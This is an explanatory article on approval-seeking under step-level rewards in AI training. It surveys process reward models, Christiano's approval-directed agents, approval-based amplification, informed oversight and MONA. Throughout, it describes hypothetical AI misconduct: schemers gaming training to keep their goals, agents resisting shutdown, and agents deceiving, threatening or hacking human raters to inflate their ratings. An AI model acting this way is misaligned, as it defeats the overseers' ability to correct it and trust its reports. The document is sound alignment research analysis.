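# Approval-Seeking Under Step-Level Rewards

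## What is a step reward, and why was it expected to discourage gaming?

A step reward, also known as a process reward, is a score that an AI model receives during training for a single reasoning step or action, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result of the task. Researchers proposed step rewards in the early 2020s partly to make reasoning more reliable and partly as a safety measure, because a model rewarded for each step should gain less from reaching good results by illegitimate means. Whether the safety measure works is disputed. A model can score well by taking good steps, but also by learning what its grader rates highly. In this debate, approval means a grader's judgement that a step is good, made without observing what the step leads to. Approval-seeking means choosing steps because the grader will probably approve of them, whether or not they are good.

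### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning a model produces some behaviour, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. The grader can be a person, another trained model or a program. For language models, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the goal of training as maximising an expected sum of rewards:

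$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $r_t$ is the reward at position $t$ of the response. Developers often subtract a penalty if the model drifts too far from the starting model. An outcome reward sets every $r_t$ to zero except the last, while a step reward puts a score at the end of each reasoning step.

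Take a small problem. A cook buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 6 eggs and divides the rest equally among 5 cakes; how many eggs go into each cake? A sound solution runs 36, then 30, then 6. Suppose the model writes this instead:

| Step | What the model writes | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 boxes of 12 make 36 eggs | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 − 6 = 32 eggs are left | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 ÷ 5 = 6, so each cake gets 6 eggs | 1 | 0 |

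Because the two errors cancel, the final answer of 6 matches the answer key, and an outcome grader gives this solution a total of 1, the same as the sound one. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false subtraction. Under step rewards, the faulty solution earns 1 and the sound one earns 3. An outcome grader also gives nothing to a model that gets to 36 and 30 and then gets the division wrong, so the reward doesn't reflect that most of the work was right.

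### Who grades a step

Human graders, or raters, read the problem and the model's steps, usually with some help. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also showed their raters a reference solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave theirs the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one approach. Both groups therefore knew what answer a good solution had to reach. Raters judging a business plan or a research proposal have no reference solution or known answer to check against.

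Because raters are expensive, developers often train a process reward model to score individual steps. The model usually receives only the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. Its training labels may come from raters or from sampled continuations. In the second method, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes in its review of earlier methods, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label reflects how often those completions reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the two kinds of label mean different things, since a step can be logically correct without making a right answer any more likely. A process reward model trained on continuations predicts results, so its score is not quite approval in the sense above, although it sees no results when it scores a step.

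A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades steps by following written instructions. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), for instance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked each step valid or invalid, given the problem and the correct final answer. The researchers then trained a smaller process reward model to predict those marks. Such training does not always produce a better grader. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models tended to fail on problems harder than those in the standard sets, and did worse on them than language models prompted to act as critics.

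### Reward hacking and its relatives

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. The term applies regardless of what the model represents, if anything, about its grader. Three other terms in this literature depend on what the model represents, and one example can show how they differ.

Suppose a step grader over-rates any step that contains the sentence "I have checked this twice". Training may make the sentence common, with no checking behind it, because responses that happened to contain it scored higher. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to have any idea of a grader. Now suppose the model writes the sentence because it predicts that whoever scores the steps rewards visible checking. This is reward-seeking, which means representing the grader and letting beliefs about what it rewards guide behaviour. If the model also understands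 that it is in training and aims at reward in that process, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, this is training gaming. Scheming is training gaming as a means to gain power or to protect the model's own goals later. A scheming model would add the sentence so that training does not change its goals and the developers deploy it.

The solutions could be identical in all four cases, so we cannot distinguish the cases by their scores. Reward-seeking also does not have to involve hacking. If the grader is right about what makes a good step, a model that seeks its approval will produce good steps.

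### The case for supervising process

The best-known statement of the case is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 for Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those that developers optimise end to end for a final result to those that people have broken down into understandable tasks, with direct supervision of the reasoning. They give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its plan and its parts, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

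Ought's first argument, about usefulness, is that nobody can collect outcome data for thirty-year forecasts or for most policy decisions, so a method that needs outcomes will advance other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, much faster. Its second argument, about safety, is that developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they optimise a proxy that does not fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system will raise the proxy in whatever way is easiest, which could include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. In the post's example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from returns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has used AI tools to examine them thoroughly.

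Ought did not claim that this would be easy to sustain. It acknowledged in its post that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in vision and language. The safety argument also assumes that supervisors can judge a small, self-contained step much better than a long chain of consequences. Supervising process helps only if this is true, because a step, like a result, can seem good without being good. The assumption seems plausible for a literature review, where a reader can check whether each study was a randomised trial. It is less obvious for a line of code in a large system, because the line's effects depend on the rest of the system.

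Researchers who followed Ought made the safety case more specific. The egg problem illustrates the simplest part of it. Outcome rewards reinforce whatever preceded a good result, including shortcuts, while a step grader can withhold reward from the shortcut itself. The grader can do this for harmful shortcuts as well as false subtractions, provided it recognises them.

Another part of the argument concerns long-range planning. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained on total user satisfaction. It could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because satisfied users later on mean more reward. If users instead evaluate each action by itself, the assistant can still change their preferences, but the action that does so earns no extra reward for it, so training does not select for it. Step rewards remove the incentive only under myopic training,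 which updates each step on its own reward and never on later rewards. In the formula above, the rewards add up, so an early step normally gets credit for whatever later steps earn, and an action that made the rater more lenient would benefit from the lenient scores that followed. MONA, a later method, builds on myopic training.

The remaining argument is that step rewards keep reasoning close to what people endorse. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour. They also expect it to produce reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues agree that it selects for steps humans understand. However, a step grader reads only the written reasoning, and they caution that this may not be the reasoning that produced the answer, since most of the computation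 happens inside the network.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and process-based methods on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted wrong final answers and had raters look for reasoning errors in solutions whose final answer was right. The most outcome-based method started with five worked examples in the prompt and repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. The researchers could add a reward model to either method to choose among 96 sampled solutions, and they could also train the language model against a reward model.

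| Training | Grader that selects solutions | Reasoning errors (right answers only) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with the right answer | None (majority vote) | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | None (majority vote) | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | Outcome-trained model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
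| Imitation, then training against a process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| Imitation, then training against an outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained model | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A model supervised only on its final answers got nearly as many right with far fewer labels, but it wrote many more faulty derivations. In one, it wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total. The figures are noisy, and the 19.8% rate of faulty derivations would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if only one did.

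The bottom row complicates the case for step labels, because the best result came from a reward model trained only on final answers. Its scores agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned to check steps because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers. In other domains, a bad step such as manipulating a user may raise the rating. Their argument about manipulated preferences remained untested, because grade-school arithmetic involves no user to manipulate.

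The experiment came closer to the later worry when the researchers trained against the process reward model, because they treated each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from the one that scored highest. The model then learned from the selected steps. According to the raters, reasoning errors stayed low, but the training was light, with at most five rounds of selection.

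Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems, from the MATH dataset, and a model fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4. Raters labelled steps positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. The solutions it ranked highest among many samples were correct for 78.2% of a representative set of 500 problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

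That result is limited evidence about gaming. The researchers never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, a choice they describe as deliberate. The process reward model held up well when selecting among finished solutions, which puts some pressure on a grader, but no model had the chance to learn its weaknesses. It did have weaknesses. To get the most from their raters, the researchers searched for wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly, sent these for labelling and retrained it, over ten rounds. In an earlier phase, raters judged alternative next steps and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Many of these solutions stalled in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress".

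### How developers reward reasoning models now

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 mostly did not follow this path. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against test cases, and a second term rewarded the required format. The first model trained this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics test. DeepSeek avoided both outcome-based and process-based learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's report also describes a failed early attempt to use process reward models. It failed in part because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. For general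 requests, DeepSeek used learned models of human preference, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked hacking.

*PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the general name for this approach, as the dominant way to train for reasoning, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) finds that recent studies of it almost exclusively reward the final answer. JetBrains's Mellum 2 is a typical case. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers didn't need a reward model because every training prompt allowed a programmatic check. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which a language-model judge scores responses against a list of written criteria. Step rewards are still used, but mainly in combination with outcome rewards.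 Liu and colleagues list several such hybrids, including one that counts the process reward only when the outcome is correct. These are all published methods, and closed laboratories may use others.

The original complaint about outcome rewards persists. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone, and concludes that rewarding outcomes does not ensure verifiable reasoning. The history also affects how to read the evidence on approval-seeking, because most direct evidence of models reasoning about their graders comes from models whose developers have not said that they used step rewards. That evidence shows what capable models do under some kind of reward, and applying it to step rewards requires a further inference.

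Step rewards can themselves be gamed. Let $q$ be the quality of a step and $e$ the grader's error, so that the grader's score is $g = q + e$. Training raises $g$. When the highest-scoring of 96 candidate steps wins, it may win because $q$ is high or because $e$ is, and the procedure can't distinguish the two. *VeriGate* (2026) makes this point about process reward models, which are learned and so can be biased, miscalibrated and open to hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that these models make gaming possible again at the level of steps, after programmatic checks had removed it at the level of outcomes. Models have since exploited such graders.

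Human raters also make mistakes, even on mathematics problems with known answers. Lightman and colleagues accepted raters who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test, and Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their step labels because raters disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. In every case, training optimises the grader's score for a step, which matches the step's quality only when the grader is right.

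## Why would anyone build an agent to seek approval?

Approval-seeking can be an accidental fault of training or a deliberate design choice. In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by estimating what its user would think of it. He wanted an alternative to agents that pursue a final goal, because their behaviour depends on whether the designers specified the goal correctly. The proposal came several years before step rewards for language models. It is an argument about how a capable agent ought to work, not evidence of how trained models behave.

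### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's explanation has two characters. Hugh is a human, and Arthur is an AI agent that acts for him. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. If $V(a)$ is how good Hugh would judge action $a$ to be, upon reflection, then Arthur follows the rule

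$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

The expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. A goal-directed agent needs a utility function $U$ that assigns a value to each outcome $o$, and it chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(o)\mid a]$$

Both rules involve maximising something, and consequences matter in both, but the rules differ in whose forecast of the consequences counts. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the strongest move it can find, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think strongest. Hugh should rate an action by the results he expects from it, so Arthur gets no credit for good results that Hugh didn't foresee. MONA later formalised this arrangement.

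Suppose Hugh manages a clinic where patients wait 35 minutes on average, and Arthur can change the average wait in three ways. The figures are invented.

| Action | Recorded wait | Real wait | Hugh's rating on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an hour earlier | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.7 |
| Start the clock only when a nurse calls the patient | 2 minutes | 35 minutes | 0.1 |
| Reorder appointments by a statistical method that Hugh can't follow | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.4 |

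If the designers define $U$ as a short recorded wait, a goal-directed agent changes the clock, while the approval-directed agent opens the clinic earlier. Nobody has to anticipate the clock trick, because Hugh only has to recognise it as a trick. But if the designers managed to write the real waiting time into $U$, the goal-directed agent would reorder the appointments, and patients would wait 12 minutes instead of 20.

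### What Christiano expected to gain

To write down $U$, somebody has to say how good an entire future would be. Christiano thought that a person could do this well only after extreme reflection, which would include learning more than humanity now knows and settling what kind of society we want. Rating an action takes much less reflection. In one of his examples, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh can rate the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by judging which box is more likely to contain it given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. People can do this today with help from AI assistants, and developers can use their ratings as training data.

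The design also lets people change their minds. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected agent would no longer pursue that goal. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of it resisting. If Hugh tells Arthur to shut down and Arthur calculates that it could serve Hugh better by staying on, it has a reason to stay on only if that calculation would persuade Hugh.

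Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to tolerate errors. He predicted that if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do half-hearted work, and Hugh will notice and fix the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a motive to hide it. In a later essay on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, Christiano extended this claim to "act-based" agents, which also include agents that imitate what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn the user's short-term preferences. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. Christiano therefore pictured a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations of human preferences around the correct one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which should eventually lead it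 to the right behaviour.

The prediction about an apathetic Hugh seems too optimistic. Christiano made an exception for a Hugh who approves of actions that conceal the mistake, but Hugh could easily do that. A hurried Hugh might read "measure waiting time from the nurse's first call" as a tidier definition and rate it 0.8. If Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings accurately, it will predict this one too. Arthur will tend to pick actions that Hugh over-rates, just as the highest-scoring of many candidate steps tends to be over-rated.

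### The action must look good to both

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would look good to Hugh. Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able, which is why the clinic did not get its better appointment system. On Arbital, he called limited foresight the fundamental drawback of act-based agents, and also part of the reason they are robust. The agent won't go ahead with a plan if the user can't see how it would help, whether the plan is brilliant or harmful.

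Christiano's answer was to make Hugh more capable. Hugh can consult other AI agents, delegate the rating to people he trusts, and take days over a decision that Arthur makes in seconds. He doesn't have to be as clever as Arthur, but he has to come close. Christiano hoped to keep the gap small by using each generation of agents to help people assess a slightly stronger one, an idea he developed into a research programme called iterated amplification.

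Hugh's ratings also have to account for what Arthur doesn't know. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Ratings that reflect the stakes would prevent this. Suppose instead that Hugh rates the detour 0.995 in either case, and rates the crossing 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. The detour then has an expected rating of 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur takes the detour. To choose such ratings, Hugh needs to understand what Arthur is unsure about and be able to rate steps on a finer scale than right or wrong.

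### Actual, reflective and predicted approval

"Hugh's approval" can mean several things, and an agent would game each of them differently. His actual rating, $A$, is the number he enters. His reflective rating, $R$, is the number he would enter after several hours of thought with capable help. A predicted rating, $P$, is a model's estimate of either one, learned from examples. Christiano's rule uses the reflective rating, but training data usually consist of actual ratings, and an agent that acts thousands of times a day needs predicted ones.

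Let $q$ again be the quality of an action and $e$ the error in its score. For a model that predicts actual ratings, the error is

$$e=(R-q)+(A-R)+(P-A)$$

The term $R-q$ is the error Hugh would make even after reflection, $A-R$ is the error caused by haste, deception or tampering, and $P-A$ is the error in what the model has learned about him. An agent can raise its score by increasing any of these terms without improving $q$.

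| Target | How an agent could score well with a bad action |
|---|---|
| Actual rating | Exploit Hugh's haste or ignorance, deceive or threaten him, or take over the device on which he enters ratings |
| Reflective rating | Find an action that would mislead Hugh even after hours of thought with help |
| Predicted rating | Find an action that the predictor over-rates, perhaps because it resembles nothing in the training data |

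The actual rating is the most exposed to tampering, because an action can change Hugh or his equipment before he enters the number. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting feedback on one action while the agent carries out another, chosen independently, so that an action that corrupts the feedback does not thereby raise its own rating. The paper shows that this keeps the agent's incentives aligned for a natural class of feedback corruptions, and its algorithms also worked in complex 3D environments.

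Christiano had relied on a similar separation, which he explained with a choice between doing nothing and hacking Hugh's judgement. Suppose the unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.6 and the hack 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate them 0.2 and 1. An agent that maximises the rating it will actually receive compares 0.6 with 1, and hacks. Arthur compares the two actions as the same Hugh would judge them, without knowing which Hugh that will be. If $p$ is Arthur's probability that the hack will happen, it hacks only if

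$$0.1(1-p)+1\cdot p \;>\; 0.6(1-p)+0.2p$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 0.38. If Arthur expects not to hack, it doesn't hack, but if it expects to hack, it has a reason to do so. Christiano acknowledged that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling. He put more weight on two other protections: making each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened.

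The reflective rating is what an untouched Hugh would say after a few hours of thought, so threatening the real Hugh or hacking his keyboard doesn't change it. A misleading argument still could, if it survived those hours. Reflection might also change Hugh's values. Christiano worried that someone who thought for a very long time, or who came to suspect that he was in a simulation, might care less about the real world, so he preferred a few hours under normal conditions. In practice, nobody can observe a reflective rating without having Hugh do the reflection, and the result is then the actual rating of a well-informed Hugh.

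A predictor can make mistakes that Hugh would not. A process reward model trained on raters' labels predicts their actual ratings, but it may over-rate a step that any rater would reject. A more accurate predictor avoids that error but reproduces Hugh's own mistakes, which later work discusses as the "human simulator" problem. Another risk is that a model trained on ratings people enter over time learns to predict whatever ends up in the record. If someone displaced Hugh and entered ratings in his place, an agent that foresaw this might start acting to please the usurper.

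### Following a predictor or training for approval

Suppose Arthur could deceive Hugh so thoroughly that Hugh would rate the deception highly. If developers train a policy to maximise approval, a successful deception earns a high rating and becomes more common. An agent that follows an approval predictor instead checks the plan against its current model of Hugh before acting. The current Hugh is not deceived and would object, so the plan gets a low score.

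Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, drew this contrast in 2018, and *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to it. Demski compared it with an older idea about agents with utility functions. An agent that tries to maximize the function's output will edit the function, but if it judges plans by its current function, a plan to edit the function will generally score badly. An approval-directed agent uses the current human's judgement in the same way.

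The 2026 essay adds an analogy from psychology. Alex admires someone who prizes honesty and would love to have that person's praise. Yet he doesn't want to get it by a trick, because when he makes his plans, he imagines that person being appalled by the trick. The analogy suggests that an intelligent mind can want approval without wanting to get it by trickery, but the essay doesn't claim that developers know how to produce this in a machine.

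Demski saw two difficulties. A capable agent might evaluate billions of plans, many in terms that no human could interpret, so a learned model would have to stand in for Hugh, and its judgments might diverge from his. Hugh's knowledge would also limit the model. If the agent is inventing new technology and considers a plan in terms that Hugh has never heard of, a model of Hugh can't judge whether the plan is good. An agent trained on Hugh's evaluation of results is less constrained, since Hugh can look at what the plan produced.

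Defenders of the predictor version argue that its mistakes should be relatively harmless. To work against people, an agent needs a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as gathering resources and avoiding correction. Maximising a signal over time tends to produce this pattern, while scattered prediction errors probably would not. The argument is plausible when the agent considers a short list of ordinary actions. But if it searches a vast number of actions for the highest predicted rating, the search will find the predictor's errors.

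When researchers use a process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, the system follows the reward model's predictions. When they update the model that writes the solutions on its step scores, they train it for approval, and it may or may not come to represent its grader. Theory alone can't settle whether it does, and most of the direct evidence of models representing their graders comes from models not known to have been trained on step rewards.

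Christiano's own concrete design trains Arthur on approval. Arthur usually acts without review, but occasionally the system sends a description of the proposed action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1 with help from other agents of the same kind. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring actions more likely. Christiano recognised that such an agent might find unintended ways to win approval, and he considered extending approval to its internal reasoning as one response. Hugh would disapprove of a thought process that searched for security flaws in the rating system, so an agent whose thinking followed his approval would not run the search. Christiano did not know how to build this, because standard training adjusts a network's internal workings according to its outputs. Step rewards on written reasoning come fairly close, but the grader sees only what the model writes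 down.

### Would a slightly wrong model of Hugh be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that act-based agents would be as robust as Christiano claimed. Christiano summarised the objection in a comment on his Arbital essay. A model that learns to predict people might predict that they approve of actions that maximise expected utility, but the utility function it learns might differ from theirs. It could then predict that they would approve of killing its users, or of some other irreversible action, because that action maximises the utility it has learned.

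Christiano thought this prediction would look comically bad to a human, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to detect that it is bad, or at least uncertain. He granted that it might seem so obviously wrong partly because we are humans predicting other humans. But he still thought it was easy to predict that people generally don't endorse actions that kill them.

In another comment, Ryan Carey pointed out that the answer depends on how the agent chooses. If it samples from roughly the range of actions that people take, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it optimises over everything it could do, it may choose an extreme action that nobody foresaw, with potentially catastrophic results. Carey's point seems right, and it limits what Christiano's example can show. An agent may know that Hugh doesn't want to die and still misjudge an unfamiliar action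 whose harm is hard to see. Most of what a step grader judges, such as a line of code or a move in an argument, more closely resembles the unfamiliar action.

### Approval-based amplification

Christiano hoped that graders with AI help could keep up with the agents they grade. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed one way of doing this. He starts with a human who answers questions with help from a model, $M$, and calls the combination $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. In imitative amplification, developers train $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, let the human use the improved model, and repeat. With perfect training, the process approaches the behaviour of an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Approval-based amplification repeats the same steps but trains $M$ to maximise the approval of $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ instead of imitating it. Hubinger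 adds a training signal to lower the probability of catastrophe, as estimated by $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$.

Hubinger first asks whether we would want a model to pursue the objective. Approval compares badly with imitation here, because perfect training no longer leads to a tree made up only of people. The tree alternates between people and models, and each model maximises the approval of a human who is consulting an earlier model. Any of these models might game the approval signal, so Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee that the whole tree is safe. Developers could recover the tree of people by defining approval as closeness to what the human would have done before seeing the model's answer. But this would bring the method back towards imitation and give up much of the benefit of letting people judge answers they could not have produced.

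Hubinger also asks whether training would produce a model that pursues the intended objective. Approval is a single-step reward, so it is compatible with a myopic agent, one that does not choose outputs for their later consequences. But it also directly rewards $M$ for fooling $H$, which could make the model more prone to deception, more likely to hide facts during oversight and harder to inspect. Hubinger allows that the opposite could happen, because a model trained to provide helpful information might make the human a better overseer.

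Hubinger's last two criteria are whether developers could afford the training and whether the resulting system would be useful enough to compete. People often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to produce one, so their approval could provide a richer training signal than imitation and bring out ideas that no human would have had. It could equally bring out ideas that sound convincing but are useless. Developers will notice if such ideas fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, approval-based training will look more successful than it is. Hubinger reached these conclusions by reasoning about incentives rather than running experiments, so he could identify possible failures but not estimate how common they would be.

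### When the grader knows less than the agent

Making the grader smarter than the agent may not be enough. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why, and calls the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. In its formal version, a weaker agent $A$ produces an action $y$, and a stronger agent $B$ gives it a reward $B(y)$. $B$ cares about the action's true value, $U(y)$. If $A$ knows nothing that would let it predict $B$'s mistakes, then from $A$'s perspective, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the true value. But $A$ may have had thoughts while choosing $y$ that $B$ did not have, and $A$ can use these to predict where $B$ will go wrong.

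Suppose $A$ has to fill in part of a Sudoku, and its answer is valuable only if it belongs to some complete solution. $A$ solves the whole puzzle and gives some of the digits. $B$ can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions it finds are inconsistent with $A$'s digits, so it can't tell whether those digits belong to a complete solution. A partial solution is much like a reasoning step, and someone who grades the step alone may have the same problem as $B$. Christiano gives the example of asking for an original picture. $A$ can look at one existing picture and copy it with a few changes, but a grader would need to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying.

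One response is to let the grader see how the agent produced the action. If the agent used an attention mechanism to look at a particular painting, developers can show the grader that painting, but they may have nothing intelligible to show if the agent memorised it in its weights during training. Christiano also considered training the agent to explain its actions, but the goals of explaining helpfully and earning a high rating conflict when an explanation reveals a flaw.

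A comment on the Arbital page separates cases in which explanation should work from cases in which it probably won't. The Sudoku agent can prove that its digits are good by showing the complete solution, and a grader can easily reward it for that. But if the grader wants cat pictures with no hidden messages, there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The agent could prove that a picture does contain a message, but an agent trained on the rating has no incentive to do so.

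Christiano's concrete design therefore includes rival agents that look for faults in the proposed action and report them to the operator. He had earlier suggested passing every output through a slightly less intelligent filter, but he dropped the idea because the stronger agents might communicate with the filter implicitly. A rival can expose a deception so that the operator can correct the rating. A rival can't help if the agent being rated threatens the operator, or if an attack on the operator's computer registers approval before anyone has consulted the rival.

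## Does approving steps one at a time remove manipulation or move it?

Approving steps one at a time can remove the reward for manipulating later grades, but it leaves a reward for manipulating the current step's grade. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves a version of this claim and tests it in three experiments. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, updates each step only on that step's reward. The grader bases this reward partly on a prediction of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Christiano's approval-directed agents have much the same aim.

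### Summed rewards and myopic rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that brings the most reward over the whole task. At step $i$, in state $s_i$, it selects

$$a_i^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

The first term is the reward for the current action, and the sum covers everything that follows. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and adds approval:

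$$a_i^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and $r^{A}$ is the grader's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to cut its electricity use. The agent first writes a plan with targets, then carries out a month of work. The grader scores that work against the plan's targets. The agent could write an honest plan, an easy plan whose targets the charity has almost met already, or a persuasive plan that would achieve very little. The figures are invented.

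| Plan | Approval of the plan | Approval of the month's work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Persuasive but bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training without discounting selects the easy plan, which has the highest total approval across its steps, while myopic training selects the persuasive plan, which has the highest approval at the first step. The grader gives the same step rewards in both cases, so step rewards alone do not make training myopic.

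Neither myopic training nor summed rewards selects the honest plan. A moderate discount does not select it either, since the easy plan scores highest when $\gamma$ is above 0.8 and the persuasive plan scores highest when it is below. If the grader recognises that the persuasive plan is bad and gives it only 0.6, myopic training selects the honest plan, but summed rewards still select the easy one. The charity therefore needs both a myopic algorithm and a grader that can recognise a bad plan.

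Farquhar and colleagues distinguish the two failures. In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it, as with the persuasive plan. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward, none of which is enough alone. The easy plan is an example, because its low targets earn nothing until the agent meets them. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. It can't prevent sycophancy, for instance, because a single flattering answer can earn a high reward.

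### What the theorem proves

The main theorem in *MONA* is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. When an ordinary agent chooses action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over the current state $s_i$, every later state, and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. A MONA agent has one only over $s_i$ and the current rewards $r_i^{I}$ and $r_i^{A}$.

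The proof is short. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. By an earlier result, an agent has a control incentive over $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through $X$, to something that counts towards its objective. For an ordinary agent, there is such a path to every later reward:

$$a_i\rightarrow s_i\rightarrow s_{i+1}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow s_j\rightarrow r_j$$

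For a MONA agent, only the two rewards at step $i$ count, and later states don't affect them. The charity's agent therefore gains nothing by setting low targets for itself, because the benefit would come at the second step. It still gains from persuading the grader at the first step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

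They argue that this trade is worth accepting because single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained why in an interview with Filan (2025). An agent has more ways to trick its overseer in ten steps than in one. Over many steps it can also move into situations that people don't understand, where they may trust the numerical score more than their own judgement. This is plausible if each step is small enough for the grader to evaluate, but a single long step could contain a lot of persuasion. The argument is also an intuition about graders, not part of the theorem.

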